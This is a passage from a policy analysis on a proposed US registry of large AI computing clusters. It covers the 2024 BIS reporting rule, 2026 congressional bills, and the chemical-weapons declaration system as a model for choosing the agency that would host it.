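| Major users | To know who is training models there | Rental contracts |

The number of chips and the power supply are especially useful together because officials can check one against the other. A modern AI chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a site with 10,000 chips should draw about 20 megawatts. If it drew 100 megawatts, officials would have good reason to ask what else was using the power.

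Major users are on the list because AI developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies. Without them, the registry would identify the cloud company but not the company training the model. Owners would probably least like to disclose their major users, since these are their customers. Locations are also sensitive, because a complete list of sites would help a saboteur.

### What the registry would be for

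The simplest purpose of a registry is to know how much computing power the country has. BIS gave this reason in 2024, when it wanted to find out how many American companies had the hardware to develop powerful models so that the government could decide whether to encourage more. Approximate totals would be nearly enough for that.

Early warning requires more information, namely the names of each cluster's owners and users, but perhaps not its street address. If companies report clusters they are still planning, officials learn some months ahead who will be able to train a very large model.

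A registry might also help trace chips that go missing. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that a customer, Megaspeed, had diverted the company's chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed his earlier statement that he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. A registry of American clusters could not have settled that dispute, which was about chips abroad. It could help trace chips that a smuggler bought for a US data centre and then sent elsewhere, but only if filings gave serial numbers and somebody checked them.

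The most demanding purpose is to check compliance with a future international agreement on AI. If countries agreed to limit or monitor large clusters, each government would have to declare the clusters in its country. It would need information from their private owners, much as BIS needs information from chemical plants. Inspectors would need the clusters' exact locations. Governments could also compare one country's chip exports with another's declared clusters, as the OPCW does with chemical shipments. Starting the registry before any agreement would help, because chips that companies had bought years earlier would be much harder to trace.

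### The rule BIS proposed in 2024

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information about large computing clusters and "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose AI models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. BIS began on 26 January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing such models. On 11 September, it published a proposal for regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024).

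A company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- train an AI model using more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster that can theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second.

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A cluster exactly at the second threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the first. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third to a half of the maximum, so three to five weeks is more realistic.

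The network condition was meant to separate AI clusters from ordinary data centres. Chips training a large model must exchange results constantly, which slow links would prevent. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that two machines count as part of one cluster if fast links join them through a third. The executive order's interim definition set the speed at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS's version raised the speed and dropped the single-data-centre condition, so a company could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring buildings joined by a fast link.

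BIS relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports and records from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply powerful and reliable models. The act would also have prohibited publishing or disclosing the companies' filings unless the president determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. The proposal did not provide for sending anything to an international body.

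BIS thought that the thresholds covered between zero and 15 companies at the time. It estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each. A chemical manufacturer, by comparison, needs about five hours for its annual UDOC declaration. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions about models, which covered:

- current and planned training, and how the company protects it from attack;
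- who owns the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how the company secures them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which experts try to make the model do something dangerous;
- anything else related to safety, reliability or national security.

None of these topics is specifically about clusters. The preamble repeats the executive order's requirement to report each cluster's location and computing power, but the proposed regulation lists neither. BIS could still have asked for them, since the list of topics was a minimum.

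### How many chips reach the threshold?

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the chip model and the precision of the arithmetic, because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The proposal excluded "sparsity", a shortcut that lets a chip skip some calculations, but did not specify a number format. The table divides 10^20 by the speeds Nvidia publishes for the H100, the leading chip when the government wrote the threshold, and the B200, which is in wide use in 2026.

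| Chip | Number format | Operations per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | About 101,000 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | About 44,000 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | About 22,000 |
| B200 | 4-bit | 9 × 10^15 | About 11,000 |

Developers have traditionally trained models mostly with 16-bit numbers, so 44,000 B200s is the most natural reading. But a strict official could cite the words "theoretical maximum" to insist on a faster format, which would cut the number to a quarter. A final rule would have needed to specify the format.

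The threshold was very high in 2024. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, which opened that year with about 100,000 H100s, would have been almost exactly at it. With B200s, a company reaches the same speed with fewer than half as many chips, so a fixed threshold covers more companies over time. BIS expected this and planned to update the numbers.

### One cluster under the 2024 proposal

Suppose the rule had taken effect, and in February 2026 a cloud company decided to buy 50,000 B200s for a data centre that would open in September. The cluster could perform about 1.1 × 10^20 operations a second, just over the threshold.

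The company's next notification would be due on 15 April and would have to cover everything it planned until 15 October, so it would email BIS about the cluster five months before the opening. If BIS sent questions on 1 May, the company would have until 31 May to answer them. It would then have 14 days to complete any answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. It would notify BIS again on 15 July, while it was still planning the cluster, and on 15 October, after the cluster had opened.

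After that, if the company built nothing else and only rented the chips to others, it would have no new "applicable activities" to report. It would confirm this every quarter, for the last time on 15 July 2028, and then stop filing. The filings would not show whether the cluster was still running, or whether the company had closed it or replaced every chip with a slower one.

The cause is the wording of the second trigger. The executive order covered anyone who "possesses" a large cluster, but BIS's text covered acquiring, developing or "coming into possession" of one. These are events, so the rule would have produced something closer to a log of new clusters than a register of existing ones. A chemical manufacturer, by contrast, has to file a declaration every year its output is above the threshold, even if nothing has changed. BIS seems to have wanted more than a log, because its preamble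 describes companies reporting updates and changes for as long as they meet the requirements.

The proposal also covered companies organized under American law, including their foreign branches, and individuals in the United States. An American company would therefore have to report a cluster in the Persian Gulf, but a foreign company that owned one in Virginia without using an American subsidiary might not. Commerce's chemical rules instead cover facilities in the United States, whoever owns them. That approach would suit an international agreement better, since each country would presumably declare the clusters on its own territory.

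### The objections, and what happened to the rule

The most serious public objection to the executive order was legal. Critics, mostly Republicans and free-market groups, said Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise private software. A House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" in March 2024, and the Republican Party's platform that summer promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation.

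The critics' argument was stronger against the questions about models than against the count of clusters. The Defense Production Act expressly allows studies of industrial capacity, which includes computing power. It less clearly allows the government to demand the results of a company's safety tests every quarter. If possible future military use of a product were enough to justify such demands, the government could require regular reports from almost any industry.

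Security and paperwork were also problems. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. A single file describing every large American cluster and the protections around the most advanced models would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. BIS also asked whether companies should report quarterly. It had tried to reduce the paperwork by letting companies with nothing new to report file a simple notice, much like the "No Changes" form for chemical producers.

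Comments closed on 11 October 2024, which left the Biden administration about three months to finish the rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told agencies to review everything they had done under it.

The revocation ended the instruction to collect the data, but not BIS's power to collect it, which BIS had received through the Defense Production Act and a separate 2012 order. Another president could revive the proposal without a new law as long as the Act's information powers remain in force, but they lapse unless Congress renews them. That is a weak legal basis for a registry that would have to last for decades, and the 2024 rule's quick disappearance is good evidence of this. The chemical declarations are required under a permanent statute, so a president cannot end them by revoking an order.

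### The three bills of 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three major bills known to include registration. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with members of both parties, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

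Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July version, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who would receive registrations and incident reports. Registration falls on large developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a large frontier developer as one that meets all of these conditions:

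- it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- it had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months;
- it spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period.

A list of such companies would overlap only partly with a list of clusters. A cloud company with 200,000 chips that trains no models of its own is not a frontier developer, so it would not register. A developer that rents all its computing would register but own no cluster. A new company that had bought a huge cluster but not yet trained anything on it would not register either, although early warning would be most valuable in that case.

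The July text also lets the Under Secretary raise the 10^26 threshold, but not lower it. The chemical weapons Act restricts BIS in the same way on concentration cut-offs. The restriction could matter more for compute, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If a model trained with 10^25 operations became dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

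The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent organizations to verify models.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They released a full discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Much of the work would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce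 Department body that tests AI models.

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not mention a duty to register clusters in any of the three bills. The comparison is short and could easily have left out such a clause, so this is only moderate evidence that the bills lack one.

Even without one, the SAFE AI draft would give the government a strong reason to want the data. It would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the easiest input to measure. CAISI would have to know how much each developer has, including what it rents, to enforce a limit on it. It could ask the developers, but it would need the cluster owners' records to check their answers.

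None of this is close to taking effect. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until about July 2028.

### Proposals outside the Commerce Department

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing program in the Energy Department rather than the Commerce Department. It would be compulsory for developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

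The proposal most like a list of sites is a bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the EPA every year, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). At two kilowatts per chip, 50 megawatts is enough for about 25,000 B200s. The bill would reach somewhat smaller sites than the 2024 threshold, which takes about 88 megawatts of B200s to reach if computing power is measured in 16-bit operations. It would also cover cloud companies that train no models. But because the bill's purpose is environmental, the reports need not identify the chips or their users.

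| Proposal | Agency | Who has the main duty | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule (2024) | BIS, in Commerce | Cluster owners and model developers | 10^20 operations per second, or a training run of 10^26 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy | Developers | A set amount of computing |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | New Under Secretary in Commerce | Large developers | Training run of 10^26, plus revenue and spending |
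| MONITOR Act (2026) | New regulator in Commerce | Developers | Release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | CAISI, in Commerce | Developers | Internal use or release of a frontier model |
| Barragán–Beyer bill (2026) | EPA | AI data centres | 50 megawatts |

Commerce leads in the table, and a 2024 Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would also have put an AI regulator there. This may be partly because Commerce already houses CAISI, and it is easier to expand an existing office than to defend a new agency. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that earlier in 2026 the White House was still telling Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI.

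### What the government already knows

BIS should still have the answers to its January 2024 survey, but they are nearly three years old and came from companies developing models, not from everyone with a large cluster. BIS also licenses exports of advanced AI chips to some countries, but its export records are little help in counting the chips that stay in the United States.

CAISI probably knows more about recent models than about hardware. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it without a statute, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and IAPP described it in mid-2026 as a place for voluntary testing. A developer might mention its clusters during a test, but a cloud company that trains no models would have no reason to contact CAISI.

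The Energy Department has the best information on a few sites. It runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers at its national laboratories, and in July 2025 it chose four of its properties, including land at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres. As a landlord, it can learn a good deal about what its tenants build there. A registry's rules would have to specify whether a cluster on this land counts as a government site or a private one. Commerce settled that question for chemical plants based on whether the tenant controls how the building is used.

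## What does the chemical precedent suggest about where to place a compute registry?

The chemical precedent gives some support for putting a compute registry in an office that already understands the technology, with the State Department handling foreign governments if there is an international agreement. It gives weaker support for choosing BIS as that office. BIS knows the chip trade well, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that took a leading AI company's newest models offline, so companies may not want to tell the department where all their computers are. The comparison also has a large gap, because the chemical system implements a treaty and there is no AI treaty.

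### What writers on AI verification borrow from the OPCW

Several proposals for international AI agreements use the OPCW as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would copy the OPCW's layers of checks. Cloud companies would keep logs of who used their chips, inspectors would audit major data centres, and countries could request challenge inspections of sites they suspected of exceeding a limit. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a closer parallel, in which an AI agreement could monitor chips as the OPCW monitors precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. But the review warns that each such analogy has significant limits.

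The 2025 proposal overstates how well the chemical system works. It argues that the system's layers make covert weapons programmes difficult to maintain without detection, but Syria left a weapons production facility out of its declaration. Challenge inspections are also untested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that no country has ever used one.

Uppsala University (2026) compares the very different kinds of inspection used under other treaties. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors stayed at each other's missile plants and watched every truck that left. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, who make temporary visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

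Whether inspectors make short visits or stay on site affects which department could host them. BIS's Host Team handles about 20 short visits a year. If inspectors had to stay at data centres, the host would need permanent staff at each one too. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would begin with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips.

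None of this has to wait for a technical breakthrough. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that countries could probably verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special-purpose hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready, and that the same methods could help a government regulate its own companies.

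Most of this work is about how countries would check each other. The five lessons below about American departments are inferences from the Act, the 1999 executive order and the program's record, except where a writer is named.

### Separate offices for companies and foreign governments

BIS deals with chemical companies and State deals with the OPCW, and the United States has recently met its deadlines this way. A compute registry could use the same split, with technical staff checking chip counts and network link speeds while diplomats negotiate with China.

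But the split has little value until there is an international agreement. Without one, State would have no declarations to forward and no inspectors to admit, so giving it a veto over the filing rules would mostly add delay. The chemical program was delayed this way at the start, when the two departments fought for six months over the executive order.

Congress could avoid another such fight by naming both offices in the registry law. It could also give State its role only when an agreement takes effect.

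### A statute lasts longer than an executive order

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reached this conclusion about AI without relying on the chemical case. It argued that a robust system for tracking advanced models and critical hardware would almost certainly need new legislation. BIS's 2024 proposal ended quickly, which supports that view.

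CAISI, which also has no statute behind it, is another example. In April 2026, the White House removed the researcher chosen to lead it after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Every president since Clinton has left the 1999 executive order on chemical weapons in place, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still cites it as the source of Commerce's authority to write the rules. Its survival doesn't show that an executive order alone would last, because the Act tells the president to assign that work by executive order. A president who revoked the 1999 order would have to issue another, whereas Trump could revoke Biden's AI order without replacing it.

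A bigger problem is that mistakes in statutes also last, like the chemical Act's high cut-off for Schedule 3 mixtures. An outdated threshold would do more harm in a chip registry, because chips get faster with every generation. Congress could make the duty to file permanent and let the agency raise or lower the thresholds.

A statute also doesn't guarantee a working office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill's July text creates the new Under Secretary in a single line of the definitions. The bill authorizes no funding or special hiring powers, yet it would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules.

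### Keeping other regulators off the site

Data centre owners might want the promise that chemical companies got, that EPA and OSHA staff will stay away from inspections. That promise would weaken environmental enforcement little if Congress passed the bill described by Broadband Breakfast, because the EPA would still get annual reports from large AI data centres.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws a related lesson from American drug companies, which lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. It recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. Inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

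There is little evidence that barring regulators from inspections makes companies more cooperative. Chemical companies may admit inspectors simply because a judge would otherwise issue a warrant, and nobody seems to have compared inspections with and without environmental officials. Barring regulators can also look like a promise to ignore lawbreaking, especially to people who live next to the site.

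Cluster owners may also have more to fear from export control agents, who are the officials most likely to find an expensive violation at a data centre when they ask where missing chips went. If BIS hosted the registry, those agents would work in the same agency. A limit on how other offices can use the filings would therefore protect owners better than a list of excluded agencies.

Congress could also offer owners something in return for filing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports a similar trade, in which large clusters get easier federal permits if they meet strict cybersecurity requirements.

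### A separate channel for military and Energy Department sites

Commerce's chemical rules do not cover Defense Department and Energy Department sites, and the State Department adds those sites' declarations to the national one. A compute registry would need a similar channel, because chips at a weapons laboratory may run classified work and even their number could be secret. The Act also adapts the escort rules for government sites, where contractors may accompany inspectors if a federal employee leads them, according to the U.S. Code.

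Companies could use the channel to avoid the registry. Few chemical manufacturers would move production onto an Army base, but the Energy Department is already making room for private AI data centres on its land. If the exemption depended on who owned the land, some of the country's largest private clusters might never appear in the registry. Applying Commerce's tenant test for chemical plants would keep most of them in it.

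Foreign governments would also object if exempt sites did not file reports with anyone. An AI agreement that left out military clusters altogether would be much less valuable, since a government could do its most dangerous work there.

### A second department's signature on penalties

The Secretary of State's role in chemical penalty cases should in theory stop Commerce from using fines to pressure a company unfairly. But the only public case ended in a settlement, so nobody knows whether State would block an unfair penalty.

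Events in June 2026 better illustrate what one department can do alone. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter about two of its models, Mythos and Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could access them. S&P Global (2026) reported that Anthropic had no good way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

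The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that "is-informed" letters like this one do not need the departments' formal approval. Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

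Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the company's lack of due process was a serious problem even if the decision was justified. A second signature might have corrected a mistake, if there was one, but it might only have caused delay if the danger was as urgent as Commerce believed.

Delay matters more for AI than for chemical declarations. A late chemical declaration is still useful, but a large cluster could finish a training run within weeks. Congress could therefore let one department order a short emergency halt by itself but require two to impose a fine. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model's use, even inside the company that made it.

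### Would BIS be well informed or distrusted?

BIS would probably be both. It already classifies AI chips, licenses their export and investigates smuggling. Its work also increasingly involves data centres. In November 2026, Commerce issued a rule restricting chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requiring licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). To enforce it, BIS will presumably have to find out who owns those data centres and who uses them. A registry would collect much the same information about data centres in the United States.

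But BIS mainly knows about chips that leave the country, and it relies on others to judge what AI models can do. When members of Congress asked at a hearing whether BIS had done its own analysis before the June letter, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job. BIS's leadership also doesn't seem eager for new rules. Kessler said at the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", even as BIS sought to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

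Companies have obvious reasons to be wary of a registry at Commerce. The department's letters to them are private, and the June letter was far broader than earlier ones, which mostly concerned chip sales to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown thought that controlling access to models had created uncertainty for cloud companies. Before lifting the controls entirely, Commerce let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again. In its letter, it noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A company in a negotiation like that would not want Commerce to have a full list of its clusters and customers.

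The obvious protection is to bar BIS's export staff from using the registry, but that would prevent BIS from using it to trace smuggled chips, which is one of the best reasons for choosing BIS. Congress would have to decide which it wanted more. It could compromise by letting export investigators see a filing only when they have evidence that particular chips are missing. The chemical Act is a poor model here because it makes an exception for enforcing "any other law".

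Foreign governments would worry instead about BIS's role in export controls. BIS has hosted OPCW inspectors since 2000 while controlling chemical exports, and this does not seem to have damaged its relations with the organization. But the Convention itself requires restrictions on chemical trade, so every member has agreed to them. BIS's chip controls are aimed largely at China, whose cooperation almost any serious AI agreement would need. Chinese officials might expect BIS to use whatever it learned from an agreement to tighten those controls. Dealing with State instead would make meetings easier, but they would still know that BIS held the files.

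This could change if the United States and China reached an agreement. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the two countries that would control exports of chips and chip-making inputs, so BIS would be enforcing rules that China had helped write.

Many people in the debate would choose another office. CNN reports that much of the industry sees CAISI as its natural contact in government, while some officials prefer the National Security Agency. OpenAI also favours a stronger CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). ControlAI, an advocacy group, wants an independent regulator outside Commerce. But all of them were mainly discussing how to test or regulate AI models, and a company that welcomes CAISI as a tester might not want it to keep a list of the company's buildings.

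CAISI would also need to grow. Its budget this year is about $15 million, roughly a sixth of its British counterpart's, Transformer reported. CNN reported that at one point in 2026 the White House told CAISI to stay out of meetings with other agencies, a restriction that would make it very hard to work with State on a national declaration.

Transformer also reported that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, Defense or State, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. Commerce's yearly certification about harm to chemical companies raises a similar conflict.

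### Where the comparison fails

**No treaty limits what a compute registry could collect.** The chemical Act limits companies' reports to what the OPCW needs, so a company can check a question on the form against the text of the Convention. Without a similar limit, each new official could add questions to the compute registry, so Congress would have to list the permitted ones itself.

Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* notes that the OPCW cannot compel an AI company to disclose its safety tests. The OPCW has power over chemical companies only through national laws, and AI has no equivalent treaty or law.

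A future agreement might also need a very different registry. The 2024 proposal would have covered clusters of about 101,000 H100s, and BIS expected at most 15 companies to file. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. That threshold is about 6,000 times lower, and 16 H100s cost only around $500,000 in 2025. Universities and ordinary businesses would have to file, so an office used to working closely with a dozen companies would need to process forms in bulk. The chemical program, which handles hundreds of routine filings, would be the better model for this task only.

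**Computing capacity changes faster than chemical output.** A chemical plant may make the same products for decades, which is why a "No Changes" form makes sense. The computing used to train leading AI models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). At that rate, it quadruples between annual filings. A single data centre does not grow that steadily, but its owner can greatly increase its capacity within months by replacing its chips, without a new building.

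Annual filings would often be out of date. The chemical rules partly solve this by requiring companies to give 15 days' notice before they exceed their declared production. A compute registry could likewise require notice before an owner increases capacity by, say, a fifth. That would work better than sending everyone a form each quarter, though it depends on owners remembering to file.

An inspector at a chemical plant can look at the reactor, take a sample and talk to the people who run it. The people using a cluster may be on another continent, and its owner may not know what they are doing. The chips look the same whether they are training a new model or running an old one. An inspector who counts them can establish what the site could do, much as a UDOC declaration does for a chemical plant, but learns little about what it is doing.

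*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two proposals that would help. Chip makers and sellers would report transfers of chips, and cloud companies would report how much computing each AI developer used. Both would require reports from companies with no counterpart in the chemical system, where plants report only their own activities, not their customers' work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* objects that using the hardware to police how people use AI would violate privacy, create a security weakness and push some users underground. This objection is strong against controls built into chips and much weaker against a list of large sites, although a list could be a security weakness too.

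**Locations and capacities may be secrets.** Chemical plants are usually easy to find, so declaring one reveals little. A list of the country's largest AI clusters could help saboteurs and enemy military planners. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their agreement could leak sensitive information. BIS treats nothing on its UDOC form as automatically confidential. An AI registry would probably have to do the opposite and keep every field secret unless there was a reason to release it.

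A registry could also put trade secrets at risk. NetChoice, a technology industry group, has already raised this objection to the data-sharing requirements in a bipartisan AI bill, the Washington Examiner reported. The need for security is a reason to choose a department that is used to handling classified files, such as Energy. But strict secrecy would make it harder for Congress and the public to find out whether the registry worked well.

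### One cluster under four placements

Suppose a cloud company has 60,000 B200 chips at a site in Ohio and rents most of them to an AI developer. Congress has passed a registry law modelled on the chemical Act, with annual declarations, prompt notice of changes, escorted inspections and fines for willful violations. An international agreement lets foreign inspectors visit. The company correctly declares its 60,000 chips in February. In June it adds 30,000 more without telling anyone.

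The site should be drawing about 120 megawatts but now draws about 180. The registry office sees this in the utility's readings and sends the company two letters, which it ignores. Inspectors then visit and count 90,000 chips. The table gives one plausible way to handle the case under each placement.

| Placement | Filing | Inspection | Penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS alone | BIS checks it and sends it abroad | BIS admits and escorts the inspectors | Commerce brings and decides the case | Export staff may use the data for other purposes |
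| BIS, with State as liaison | BIS checks it; State sends it abroad | State authorizes the visit; BIS escorts | BIS prepares the case; State opens and decides it | Delay, and two sets of rules |
| New Commerce regulator | The regulator checks it, with chip data from BIS | The regulator escorts, with new staff | Commerce brings and decides the case | Little money or experience at first |
| Energy Department | Energy checks it, with chip data from BIS | Energy escorts, with its computing experts | Energy brings and decides the case | Business ties to AI companies |

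The case would probably move fastest if BIS handled it alone. BIS could compare the filing with its records on the chip's maker and buyer, and it would not need another department's permission to send the inspectors. Germany's export control office sends chemical data directly to the OPCW, so the arrangement is workable. But BIS would be negotiating the visit with governments whose chip purchases it restricts. Commerce would also both accuse the company and decide its fine, and nobody outside the department except the courts would check the result.

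Adding State would barely delay the inspection if State had only six hours to notify the owner, as in the chemical system. It could be a greater obstacle to a penalty. The company ignored two letters, which is good evidence of willfulness, but BIS would still have to persuade State to open a case, and the two departments might decide that a small fine was not worth the trouble. Raising the maximum fine would do more to fix this problem than removing State from the process.

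A new Commerce regulator would put some distance between the cluster's owner and BIS's export investigators, but perhaps not much, because both offices would answer to the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the June letter personally. The regulator would also have to hire people who could identify and count 90,000 chips. Bullock argues that the government should start building this expertise early, since it takes much longer than a few months. The office would therefore have to start hiring before there is a treaty.

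The Energy Department's supercomputing staff would be the hardest to fool on site, and the department is used to protecting secrets. But it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer, and it will be the landlord of several private data centres. If the Ohio company moved its extra 30,000 chips to Energy land, the department would be investigating its own tenant. Energy would also depend on BIS to find out whether the chips had come from a buyer who was supposed to export them.

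For this cluster, BIS with State as liaison looks slightly better than the other options, provided the law restricts what export staff can do with the filing. It uses staff who already know the chips, and it gives both the company and foreign governments somebody else to deal with. If Congress thought no such restriction would hold, a properly funded Commerce regulator or the Energy Department would be the better choice. Before any agreement, State's role would be limited to penalties, and the choice would depend on whether a registry needs BIS's knowledge more than it needs companies' trust.
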